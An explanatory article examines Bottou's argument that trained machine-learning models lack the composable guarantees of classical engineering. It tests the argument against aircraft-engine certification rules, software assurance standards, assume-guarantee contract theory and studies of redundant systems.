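# Can machine learning offer guarantees like those of classical engineering? Bottou's argument and the airplane-engine comparison

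## Bottou's argument and where the airplane-engine comparison comes from

In machine learning, an algorithm fits a computer program's behaviour to examples, so no programmer has to write that behaviour out. Engineers in older fields build machines from parts whose size, strength or output is specified in advance, and they rely on those specifications when they put the parts together. People disagree about whether machine learning can supply parts of that kind, and most readers learn of the dispute through a comparison with an airplane engine.

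The comparison reached a wide audience through Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten concerns about the technique, which then dominated the field. The tenth, in section 3.10, was that deep learning is hard to engineer with. Marcus cited a talk by Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher at Facebook, who had compared machine learning to the development of an airplane engine. In Marcus's summary, airplane designers build complex systems out of simpler ones whose performance they can soundly guarantee, while machine learning "lacks the capacity to produce comparable guarantees".

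Marcus cited two other complaints alongside it. A team at Google had called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt", because a developer can quickly get a system to work in limited circumstances but can hardly guarantee that it will work on unfamiliar data, especially when it is part of a larger system. Peter Norvig, also at Google, had noted that machine learning is less transparent than classical programming and harder to debug. *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018) repeats the engine sentence word for word, along with the remarks from Google and Norvig. An article in *Open Future* draws a similar contrast with the makers of auto parts and airplanes, who must guarantee that their products work within a certain tolerance.

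### The terms of the argument

A component is a part, such as a screw or a module of a computer program, that people design, test and use as a unit within a larger system. Bottou's argument concerns a newer kind of component, the trained model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that an algorithm has fitted to data.

Most of the models in dispute are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. In Marcus's example, the input units stand for the pixels of a handwritten digit, the output units stand for the possible answers, and one or more hidden layers lie in between. Each connection has a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. Training uses an algorithm called back-propagation to adjust these numbers little by little until a picture of a 2 tends to produce the answer "2". Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton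 built the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. It had 60 million such numbers, and they trained it on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories. Developers can identify each number only by its position in the network, whereas a variable in an ordinary program usually has a name that explains its purpose.

Developers cannot tell how a model will behave by looking at its numbers, so they measure its behaviour. They fit the model to one set of examples, the training data, and count its errors on a separate set, the test data. A low error count is evidence that the model will make few errors on further data of the same kind. If the data in use differ from the training or test data, which is called a distribution shift, the test error rate may no longer apply.

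In 1997, Marcus trained simple networks to copy binary numbers from input to output. The number 7, for example, switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. All the training numbers were even. The networks learned to copy them and some new even numbers, but failed on every odd number, copying 15 as 14. The unit for 1 is off in every even number, so the training data had no examples of what to do when it was on. A test set of even numbers would not have exposed this failure.

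A specification states precisely what a component must do and under which conditions. A contract is a promise that the component's behaviour will meet a stated specification if its inputs and surroundings meet stated assumptions. For a routine that sorts lists, the assumption might be that it receives a list of numbers, and the specification that it returns the same numbers in ascending order. The idea is old in software, and *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023) cites work on it by Hoare from 1969 and by Meyer from 1988. That study deals with the rules a programmer must follow when calling a machine-learning library, whereas Bottou was concerned with guarantees about the finished model's answers.

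A guarantee is a claim about behaviour, together with the conditions under which it holds and the proof, statistics or established engineering evidence that supports it. Composition means deriving a claim about a whole system from claims about its components.

### The keynote

Bottou gave the talk in Lille on the morning of 7 July 2015, as an invited keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading research meeting. The conference programme, ICML's *32nd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2015), lists it as "Two high stakes challenges in machine learning"; the slides have a slightly plainer title.

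The slides, *Two big challenges in machine learning* (Bottou, 2015), begin by counting the parts, down to the smallest screw, in an automobile (about 30,000) and an airplane (about 3,000,000). Engineers can cope with such numbers because they use many copies of a standard screw of known size, strength and weight instead of designing the alloy and thread of each one. They treat an assembly of parts the same way, relying on its specification. Bottou calls thinking with the specifications instead of the details "abstraction".

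Bottou said that abstractions leak in physical engineering, meaning that a designer sometimes has to look inside a part, and this limits the complexity of what people can build. Abstractions in mathematics do not leak, since anyone may use a theorem without rechecking its proof. Bottou placed computer programs near the mathematical end. In theory a programmer needs to know only a module's specification, and in practice leaks occur, though fewer than in physical engineering. The sizes he listed illustrate the link between fewer leaks and greater complexity more than they test it. A processor has about 3 billion transistors, Microsoft Office about 40 million lines of code, and the Debian operating system about 400 million. Bottou warned that lines of code are a different measure from parts, since many parts are identical and lines of code rarely are. Software also grows large because copying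 it costs almost nothing and it does not wear out.

Machine learning disrupts this arrangement because people use it for tasks that nobody can specify exactly, such as telling whether a drawing shows a mouse, yet the resulting model has to work inside ordinary software. Bottou illustrated the problem with an invented product, "DeepVisotron", which detects 1,000 categories of object with "less than 1% errors", and asked what sort of contract that is. The figure is the error rate on a particular test set, not a random chance of failure on each picture, and the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution of images changes. Someone whose pictures all resemble the ones the model gets wrong could see errors nearly every time, even though the advertised figure would still be true of the test set.

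Bottou calls a promise of this sort a weak contract, and he explained it with the experiences of two programmers. One finds an inventive use for a sorting routine, and the new program works because the routine sorts even strange data. The other finds an equally inventive use for a trained object recogniser, but the pictures do not resemble the test data, so the recogniser outputs nonsense and the program fails. Collecting new data and retraining "may help … or may not". Neither would have done anything wrong in ordinary programming, where much of the productivity comes from reusing other people's modules in unforeseen ways. Bottou still held this view eight years later, when his slides for a seminar at the Collège de France brought back the same invented product under the heading "Statistical guarantees are brittle" (Bottou, 2023).

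A system may also contain the learning algorithm itself, which keeps retraining while the system runs. The module's output then depends on its training data, which depend on every other module. Bottou illustrated this difficulty with a model of clicks on web pages and with two teams whose code distorts each other's measurements.

The talk's other theme was that machine learning had advanced for decades by relying on a single kind of experiment, fitting a model to a training set and reporting its score on a test set. Bottou argued that such experiments would not be enough for data that machines collect and nobody checks, or for systems meant to recognise a concept wherever it appears.

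He also proposed remedies, under the heading "ML with stronger contracts". One was to reward coverage instead of average accuracy, for instance by letting a model decline to answer where it has no good basis. The choice of measure matters for search queries, for example, because a few are extremely common and most are rare. The common queries dominate average accuracy, so each doubling of the data improves it less, but the number of distinct queries a model can learn to answer keeps growing. Bottou also suggested ways to share work that do not rely on a finished model's contract, such as passing on the training software with the data, or reusing the internal features a network has learned.

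### The engine in the slides

Marcus's summary preserves Bottou's central contrast between systems whose designers can rely on guarantees about the simpler parts and systems whose designers cannot. The source of the engine comparison is harder to trace, because none of Bottou's slides compares machine learning to the development of an airplane engine. The slides do mention an engine cooling assembly, which a designer cannot always treat as a simple block with a simple specification because it can have "complicated heat inertia". They mention airplanes only to give a count of parts. When Bottou compares a trained model with something that has a dependable contract, he uses the sorting routine.

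The talk abstract that Bottou (2015) posted on his own site mentions internet services, self-driving vehicles and software engineering, but it doesn't mention an engine either. An attendee's notes, datawookie's *ICML 2015 (Lille, France)* (2015), also don't mention one, though they are brief and their author warned readers not to rely on them.

Bottou may have made the airplane-engine comparison aloud in his talk, and Marcus could have been drawing on that. Nine days after the talk, the organisers announced in ICML's *video recording* (2015) that they had recorded every talk of the main conference, and the blog Nuit Blanche (2015) reported at the end of October that the videos were out. The written evidence supports crediting Bottou with the argument and Marcus with the comparison.

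The difference changes the standard that machine learning has to meet. In his slides, Bottou treats logic as the model of good order, with software close behind and abstractions leaking more in mechanical engineering. In Marcus's sentence, the model is aviation. A correct sorting routine works on every list that meets its assumptions, but no engine maker can guarantee that an engine will work in every kind of weather. A trained model might therefore offer much weaker guarantees than the sorting routine and still be comparable to the engine.

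Marcus's wording is also harsher than Bottou's. Lacking the capacity for guarantees sounds like a permanent defect, whereas Bottou described a challenge and suggested ways to meet it. But Marcus softened this in the section's heading, where he described deep learning as difficult to engineer with "thus far."

### The argument in four premises

Bottou did not number his steps. Put together with Marcus's summary, the argument comes to this:

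1. Complex artefacts are reliable because designers work from the specifications of components and can ignore their insides.
2. Those specifications hold wherever people use the component properly.
3. The promise that comes with a trained model holds only for data like the data on which its developers tested it.
4. Promises of that kind do not combine into a promise about a larger system.

Therefore, systems built from trained models lack guarantees comparable to those of classical engineering.

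Only premise 3 appears in the slides roughly as written here. Bottou's point about specifications was about how complex a thing people can build, and the step from complexity to reliability comes more from Marcus's phrase about sound guarantees of performance. Premise 4 is an interpretation of the story about the inventive programmer, whose program fails even though the recogniser inside it violates no guarantee.

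The evidence for premise 1 has to come from engineering practice, specifically how designers of aircraft and large programs work, how often they must look inside a part, and what causes failures. If large machines are reliable mainly because of tests of the finished product and years of repairs in service, rather than because of specifications, the same methods might justify trusting trained models.

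The evidence for premise 2 is the test records of parts and the conditions attached to them, and much depends on what "properly" means. *Open Future* cites the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, which sealed in warm weather but failed in a cold-weather launch. A physical component's guarantee, too, holds only under its stated conditions. Physical parts and learned models may differ in whether the user can tell in time that those conditions no longer hold. An engineer can read the temperature off a thermometer, but it is much less obvious what to measure to learn whether today's pictures resemble last year's test set.

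Researchers can test premise 3 directly by running a model on altered data and counting its errors again. Marcus cites a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on models that answered questions about a short passage. When Jia and Liang inserted a distracting sentence into the passage, average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Those models are long obsolete, so the figures illustrate the method but do not show how large the drop would be today. A mathematical proof could count against the premise, because it could guarantee that a network behaves in a certain way for every input in a stated set, without relying on a test set.

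Premise 4 is partly a mathematical question about when error rates measured on separate models limit the error rate of a system that joins them. It is also partly an empirical question, because people do join trained models and the results often work. Bottou himself had explained how to build such a system in *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011). His example was a program that reads printed pages, built by training one model to cut the page into characters, another to recognise single characters and a third to capture the regularities of the language, then connecting them and fine-tuning the whole. Fine-tuning alters the models, so the error rates their developers measured separately no longer describe them, and finding the program's error rate requires testing the whole program.

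## What is guaranteed about an aircraft engine, and how

An engine needs a certificate from an aviation authority before it can power an airliner. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies engines under rules called Part 33. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses its Certification Specifications for Engines (CS-E). These rules set out what a manufacturer has to show and what evidence the authority will accept, so they are a good place to test premise 1, that complex machines are reliable because designers work from the specifications of parts and ignore their insides.

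### The limit on hazardous failures

Manufacturers must analyse every failure that they can reasonably expect and estimate how often the serious ones will happen. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007) lists seven "hazardous engine effects":

- high-energy debris escapes from the engine
- toxic air reaches the cabin
- the engine pushes strongly in the wrong direction
- a fire burns out of control
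- the engine breaks off its mount
- the engine releases its propeller
- the crew cannot shut the engine down

Such effects must be "extremely remote", meaning a probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹) per engine flight hour. Less severe "major" effects may occur up to once in 100,000 hours.

The FAA's *Guidance Material for 14 CFR § 33.75, Safety Analysis* (2007) describes two ways to meet the limit for each hazardous effect. The manufacturer can add up the probabilities of all the failures that could cause the effect and show that the total does not exceed 10⁻⁷. Alternatively, it can show that each cause has a probability below 10⁻⁸, without adding them up. Eleven causes just under 10⁻⁸ could together exceed 10⁻⁷, so the second method depends on a judgement that few causes come close to 10⁻⁸.

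A fleet of 1,000 twin-engine airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would run its engines for a total of 6 million hours a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per engine hour, the fleet would suffer each kind of hazardous effect about 0.6 times a year.

The FAA classes an engine simply stopping as a "minor" effect, so loss of thrust is not on the list. It expects engines to stop in service and assumes that the aircraft can still fly under control when this happens. The certificate therefore guarantees much more about how an engine fails than about whether it will keep running.

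The rule also states that "absolute proof is not possible" for probabilities this low, and manufacturers may rely on engineering judgement, past experience, and sound design and testing. For some of the most dangerous parts, such as discs, they don't have to give a failure probability at all. A disc is the heavy wheel that holds a ring of blades, and if it bursts, the pieces are likely to go through the engine casing. The FAA accepts that nobody can reasonably estimate the probability of a burst, so it leaves discs out of the sum and requires manufacturers to meet detailed standards for material, strength and service life.

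Numerical limits are also fairly recent in the American rule. The FAA's *Safety analysis* (1984) required only an analysis showing that no "probable" failure would make the engine catch fire, burst, overload its supports or become impossible to shut down.

### How this relates to one in a billion

The better-known figure in aviation safety is one in a billion, and it applies to aircraft systems. Under FAA and EASA guidance, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Regulators derived the figure from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from faults in aircraft systems, so the target for all systems together became 10⁻⁷. Regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100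 possible catastrophic failures:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each one.

The engine limit can be a hundred times looser because a hazardous engine effect does not always destroy the aircraft. For example, escaping debris may miss every critical part. But the FAA warns that the rules for a particular aircraft may be stricter than those for the engine, and advises the engine and aircraft manufacturers to coordinate.

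The paperwork between the engine maker and the aircraft designer closely resembles a contract in the software sense. If the engine's safety analysis relies on equipment or maintenance outside the engine maker's control, the installation instructions must state that assumption. An aircraft designer can then use the engine by relying largely on its documents, as premise 1 says, though the premise fits less well inside the engine.

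### Where the confidence comes from

Discs are the clearest example of confidence based on physical theory. The FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2007) requires a limit on the number of flights for each disc, shaft or other major part whose failure would probably be hazardous. The FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (2009) describes how to calculate this limit. Engineers begin with a typical flight, from engine start to shutdown. They work out the speeds, pressures and temperatures inside the engine at each stage, then the heat that reaches the disc, then the stress at every point where a crack might start, such as a hole or a slot for a blade. They compare these stresses with the results of laboratory tests in which samples of the metal were loaded repeatedly until they cracked.

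A disc's life limit is the number of flights after which about one disc in 1,000 would have a crack roughly 0.8 mm long. Airlines must retire every disc at that point, including the 999 without a crack. The FAA can lower the limit further by applying a safety factor. If engineers lack the data for a fuller risk calculation, they must also show that a disc with a surface crack of that size would last another 3,000 flights or half its certified life, whichever is less.

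Other parts have simpler margins. Under EASA's *CS-E* (2025), a casing or pipe that holds high pressure must withstand at least 1.5 times its maximum working pressure for one minute without bursting.

The designer of a disc still has to study the inside of the part. The calculation depends on the structure of the metal, the stresses left in it by manufacture, and the heat and loads from neighbouring parts. When the work is finished, an airline can treat the disc as a part number with a limit on flights. Premise 1 describes the airline's position well, but the airline can ignore the inside of the disc only because the manufacturer studied it closely.

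The calculated life also assumes that later discs will be like the ones the engineers tested, so manufacturers fix the production process and need engineering approval to change it. A separate service plan covers maintenance and repair, and must also keep the assumptions about use accurate. If airlines fly the engine harder than the engineers predicted, the safe life may be shorter. This is similar to distribution shift in machine learning, and manufacturers can check for it by recording how airlines fly the engine.

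Inspectors also look for cracks with ultrasound, electric currents or penetrating dye, but they can miss some, and overlooked cracks have led to hazardous failures in service. The FAA wants estimates of the chance of finding a flaw to be based on test data or experience, and it lists the inspector's eyesight and attention span among the factors that can affect that chance.

Manufacturers use destructive tests for blades. Blades can break for reasons that no life calculation covers, such as stones or birds entering the engine, and EASA does not accept the requirements for critical parts as proof that blade failure is extremely remote. The manufacturer has to show that the engine can withstand the failure. Under *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests* (1984) in the Code of Federal Regulations, testers release the most critical fan or compressor blade at the highest permitted speed. The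 engine must contain the damage for at least 15 seconds without catching fire or breaking its mounts, unless the damage stops the engine sooner. A similar test covers a turbine blade, though analysis can replace the less severe of the two tests.

*Bird ingestion*, a section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets similarly exact conditions for bird tests. Testers fire one large bird, or an approved substitute, into an airliner engine at 200 knots. The bird must weigh at least 1.85 kg for the smallest engines and 3.65 kg for the largest. The engine may stop, but it must not cause a hazardous effect. In the test for medium-sized flocking birds, an engine with an inlet of about 4 square metres takes in three 1.15 kg birds within about a second. The engine must lose no more than a quarter of its thrust and then run for 20 minutes at various power settings.

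Regulators have changed these conditions as they learned from accidents and other experience in service. A chart in the FAA's *Turbine Engine Bird Ingestion Standards* shows no bird standard before 1965. In 1976, after an accident to a wide-body airliner, US investigators recommended tests with more birds, of sizes that engines had actually encountered. The FAA responded by sponsoring an industry-wide study of bird strikes, which led to a new rule in 2000. In 2007 regulators added a test for heavier flocking birds because, according to the FAA (2013), the older tests had not covered birds of that size or accounted for their growing population.

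In January 2009 an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese, lost nearly all thrust in both engines and came down in the Hudson River. The safety analysis considers one engine at a time, and by its definitions the loss of thrust in each engine was a minor effect. In 2023 the FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* added a test at the lower fan speeds that pilots use while climbing or approaching an airport, because more of a bird can enter the engine's core at those speeds.

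Manufacturers and the FAA have also used service records to find and rank engine safety problems, so they can deal with the worst first. Such records can expose a danger the designers never thought of, but only after it has appeared in flight.

### Software without a failure rate

A computer controls the fuel supply of a modern airliner engine. The safety analysis has to include this control system, but nobody assigns its software a failure rate as they would for a valve or a sensor. Software doesn't wear out. If a program contains a mistake, every copy has it and will go wrong when given the inputs that trigger it. Also, no feasible amount of testing could show that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours.

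Authorities instead accept evidence about how carefully people developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American aviation standards body. It has five assurance levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. For many level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

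Level A also requires testing thorough enough to show that each condition in the code can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program cuts the fuel if the engine is turning too fast and the speed sensor is working. Testers must try the case where both conditions are true and the two cases where only one is.

RTCA cautions in the standard that a software level is not a failure rate. Meeting the objectives gives good reason to believe that the code satisfies its requirements, but the requirements can still be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software largely did what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

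Conventional engine software developed under DO-178C has no proven failure rate, which weakens any argument that machine learning falls short of aviation merely because a trained model lacks one. However, the developers of engine software can trace a requirement to particular lines of code, which nobody can do with a neural network's fitted numbers.

### When the guarantee on a disc failed

Pratt & Whitney makes the PW1100G geared turbofan, one of two engine options for the Airbus A320neo. The company makes some of the engine's discs by compressing and forging nickel-alloy powder. Between late 2015 and 2021, contaminants got into some of the powder. A foreign particle inside a finished disc can start a crack long before the end of the disc's calculated life.

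In December 2022 a compressor rotor broke apart in one of these engines during takeoff, and the crew stopped the plane on the runway. Investigators found a flaw in the powdered nickel. RTX disclosed the wider problem in July 2023, as Defense Daily reported, and said that airlines would have to remove about 1,200 engines for inspection within a year. In September 2023 it estimated that there would be 600 to 700 more engine removals through 2026 than it had planned, and that an average of 350 aircraft would be grounded from 2024 to 2026. Charges for the problem contributed to RTX's $984 million loss in the third quarter of 2023, according to Defense Daily's *RTX Bounces Back With Strong Third Quarter*.

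The remedy was to take the engines apart, examine the discs with ultrasound and replace those that were cracked or had reached new, shorter limits. Airlines did not have to scrap every engine, partly because regulators require manufacturers to keep records of how they made each critical part. From those records, Pratt & Whitney could work out which discs might contain the contaminated powder.

The danger was already known. Engineers had traditionally calculated disc life on the assumption that the metal had no flaws. In 2007 the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts* required manufacturers to consider the effects of flaws, and two years later the FAA gave ceramic particles in powdered metal as an example. The geared turbofan problem was a failure to control manufacture, not a failure of the physical theory of fatigue, and suspect discs flew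 for years before anyone understood its extent.

The repairs have taken a long time. RTX expected its payments to customers over the powdered metal to fall in 2026, according to Statementdog's *雷神技術公司 (RTX) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language transcript of an earnings call. In its annual report for 2025, RTX said Pratt & Whitney's maintenance output for the engine had risen by 26%. The company linked the increase to the growing number of geared turbofans in service, so the figure doesn't show how many of the suspect discs remained.

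### Machines that came before their theory

Some researchers object that it is unfair to ask machine learning for guarantees like these so early, because useful machines have often come before the theory that explains them. The best-known version of this dispute dates from December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at the machine-learning conference NIPS that machine learning had "become alchemy". Rahimi granted that alchemy had produced useful things, such as glassmaking methods and dyes, but people were now building systems that affect health care and public debate, and Rahimi wanted those to rest on rigorous knowledge. As an example, Rahimi cited an email from an engineer whose network's error rate had risen from under 25% to almost 100% after another team changed how the underlying software rounded numbers.

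Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, answered online that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked.

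LeCun was right that the steam engine came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish the founding work of thermodynamics until 1824. But steam engines were also in use well before anyone could give a good guarantee that a boiler was safe. Boilers exploded throughout those years and long afterwards. The explosion of the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi in 1865 killed more than 1,100 people.

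Theory alone did not supply that guarantee either. In 1905, half a century after physicists had established thermodynamics, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The likely cause was a crack hidden in a riveted seam, where two plates overlapped. Massachusetts wrote detailed boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted a national code in 1914. The code specified the thickness of the plates and required boilers to withstand several times their working pressure. It also required safety valves, pressure tests with water and inspection during construction. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, though better steel and insurers' inspections also contributed.

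The history of boilers therefore supports part of each position. Engineers could build useful boilers without a complete theory, and most of the codes' requirements were practical. But decades of successful use had not protected against failures. For that, engineers needed to know how boilers fail, and they needed tests and margins aimed at those failures.

### What an engineering guarantee is

An engineering guarantee is a claim that a machine or part will do a stated thing, or will fail in a stated way no more often than a given limit, as long as people make, use and maintain it as described. It covers only stated conditions, such as a bird of a certain weight or a certain number of flights. It also depends on assumptions that somebody has to keep checking, such as the purity of a metal powder. Authorities and manufacturers change the limits when experience proves them wrong.

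## When guarantees about parts add up to a guarantee about the whole

Computer scientists have an exact version of the agreement between an engine maker and an aircraft designer, called assume-guarantee reasoning. It includes a rule for combining guarantees about parts, so it helps test premise 4 of the argument, that guarantees like those for a trained model do not combine into a guarantee about a larger system.

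### Joining two contracts

Suppose a pump's maker guarantees that it delivers at least 2 litres of coolant a minute when its supply is between 11 and 13 volts. A radiator's maker guarantees that it keeps the coolant below 60 °C when it receives at least 1.5 litres a minute and the outside air is below 35 °C. The pump's guaranteed flow is more than the radiator needs, so a designer can combine the two guarantees without looking inside either part. The coolant will stay below 60 °C if the voltage is in range and the air is below 35 °C. If the pump's maker guaranteed only 1 litre a minute, the designer could conclude nothing about the temperature from the guarantees, even if every pump actually delivered 2.

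In general, if one component guarantees G₁ under assumption A₁, another guarantees G₂ under assumption A₂, and G₁ ensures A₂, then the pair guarantees both G₁ and G₂ under A₁. If G₁ ensures only part of A₂, the pair's guarantee also depends on the rest, such as an assumption about air temperature.

Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the exact definition. They call each possible course of events a behaviour. A contract is a pair of sets (A, G), where A contains the behaviours in which the assumption holds and G those in which the guarantee holds. A component satisfies the contract if, in any surroundings that meet A, it produces only behaviours in G. The composition of two contracts is the strictest contract that meets three conditions:

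- Any two components that satisfy the separate contracts satisfy the joint one when someone connects them.
- The first component and the surroundings of the whole system together meet the second component's assumption.
- The second component and those surroundings together meet the first component's assumption.

The result is a joint contract with these two parts:

guarantee = G₁ ∩ G₂
assumption = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

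In this formula, each G also includes every behaviour in which its own assumption fails, because the contract does not apply there. Under the second line, the surroundings have to meet both assumptions only when both components keep their contracts, so they need not supply anything that one component already supplies to the other.

Software that composes contracts must also eliminate quantities that only connect the parts, such as coolant flow. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) treats this elimination as the main step in computing a joint contract.

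### When each guarantee depends on the other

Now suppose the liquid also cools the power supply that provides the voltage. The cooler (the pump and radiator together) guarantees cool liquid only if it gets the right voltage, and the power supply guarantees the right voltage only if it gets cool liquid. Each provides what the other assumes, but this doesn't guarantee that both will work. If the supply overheats and its voltage is too low, neither contract is violated, because both assumptions have failed.

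Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport pointed out this circularity in *Composing Specifications*. The designer uses the guarantees to prove that every assumption holds, but the guarantees hold only if the assumptions do. *A Logical View of Composition* states that the simple rule for two such components is unsound in general, meaning it can lead to a false conclusion.

The remedy in Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) is to require each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. Suppose a step is one second. The coolant takes time to heat up, so the cooler's maker can promise that the coolant will stay below 60 °C for a second after the voltage leaves its allowed range. The power supply's maker similarly promises that the voltage will stay in range for a second after the coolant gets too hot. Both quantities start in range, and if both have been in range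 up to a given second, the guarantees keep them in range for one more. Both therefore stay in range.

This works for safety properties, which rule out some bad event, because if the event ever occurs, there is a first moment when it does. It does not work in general for guarantees that something good will eventually happen. If the contracts of two programs require each to eventually send a message once the other has sent one, both can wait forever without violating them.

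*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) showed that several circular rules, though sound, cannot derive every true claim about a joint system. It also presented a rule that can, and an efficient way to turn circular proofs into non-circular ones.

A trained model causes a different difficulty. The radiator depends on the flow it receives at a given moment, which the pump's guarantee can cover. The object recogniser in Bottou's story works only if the whole stream of pictures it receives resembles the test data, and no ordinary guarantee for a camera or a web page would cover that.

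*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, deals with this by attaching a probability to the contract. Users specify a distribution of possible runs and ask how likely a run drawn from it is to satisfy the contract. Such contracts can be combined, but the probability depends on the distribution, which can change when a new component is connected.

### The arithmetic of failure

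If a system is right only when all 100 of its modules are right, and each module is right 99% of the time independently of the others, the system is right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Without independence, it could be right anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. The figure is 99% if the modules all fail on the same inputs, and 0% if no two ever fail together, because then some module is wrong on every input.

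A designer who doesn't know whether module failures are independent can still get a guarantee by adding their probabilities. If each of the 100 modules fails at most 0.01% of the time, the system fails at most 1% of the time, no matter how the failures overlap. Engine makers do the same when they add up the probabilities of every failure that could cause a hazardous effect.

So error rates do combine, and premise 4 is too strong if it means that statistical guarantees never add up. But each module's error rate has to hold for the inputs it receives inside the system. In Bottou's page reader, one model cuts a page into characters and another recognises them. If the recogniser's developers tested it only on neatly cut characters, its error rate may not hold for the badly cut ones that the first model sometimes produces, and the combined rate may then be wrong for the page reader.

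Backup units are less effective when their failures share a cause. Two units that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that also stops the other, they will fail together about once in 10,000 uses (1/1,000 × 1/10), or 100 times as often. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared cause, so adding a third unit that the same cause can stop would hardly help.

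### Objections to the first premise

Premise 1 was that complex machines are reliable because designers work from specifications and ignore the insides of parts. Bottou concedes in his slides that abstractions leak in physical engineering, which counts against a strict reading of this premise. Besides the engine cooling assembly, he gave the example of dividing cost and weight across a whole machine. If one part is heavier, designers may have to lighten or strengthen others, so they can't settle each part's specification separately.

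The premise can still hold despite leaks if engineers can find and deal with them, as the makers of engine discs do. That is harder with a trained model, because its fitted numbers have no documented purpose.

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more serious objection. She argues that many modern accidents arise from interactions among parts that all did what their designers had specified. NASA most likely lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 because of such an interaction. Sensors in the lander's legs were meant to detect the ground, but they could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded high above it. The software stored that signal and probably shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The software requirements did not mention the false signal. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit the same pattern.

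Supporters of contracts can reply that the lander's designers had left an assumption unstated. If the software's contract had included the assumption that a signal from the legs means the lander has touched down, an engineer comparing it with the sensors' known behaviour could have seen the conflict. Incer and colleagues quote a judgement that almost all failures in joining systems occur at interfaces, primarily because of "incomplete, inconsistent, or misunderstood specifications". Contracts are meant to prevent these failures. This reply only partly succeeds, because somebody still has to think of the assumption. Leveson advises starting from the accidents that the whole system must avoid and working back to what each part must do, since no list of component specifications will reveal a missing one.

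A 1956 paper by John von Neumann, on building reliable machines from unreliable components, suggests that premise 1 may require more of the parts than is necessary. He considered computing elements that sometimes give a wrong output at random. He replaced each signal line with a bundle of lines and performed every operation many times in parallel. Further elements then brought more of the lines in each bundle into agreement with the majority. If each element fails less than about 1% of the time, a designer can make the whole machine as reliable as desired by using larger bundles, though this may take thousands of lines.

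If three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, their majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five models, the figure is about 0.001%. If errors were independent like this, voting could turn several mediocre trained models into one very reliable component.

Von Neumann's result still relies on a specification, because the designer has to know each element's failure rate and that the elements fail nearly independently. Redundant physical parts sometimes fail together. One aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

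### Twenty-seven versions of one program

That crash is an example from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which tested whether programs written separately fail independently. In multi-version, or N-version, programming, several people or teams each write their own version of the same program, and a voter takes the majority answer.

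Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

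Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which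 researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The study was limited by its use of students as programmers, although the most experienced of them also wrote a program with several faults shared by other programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

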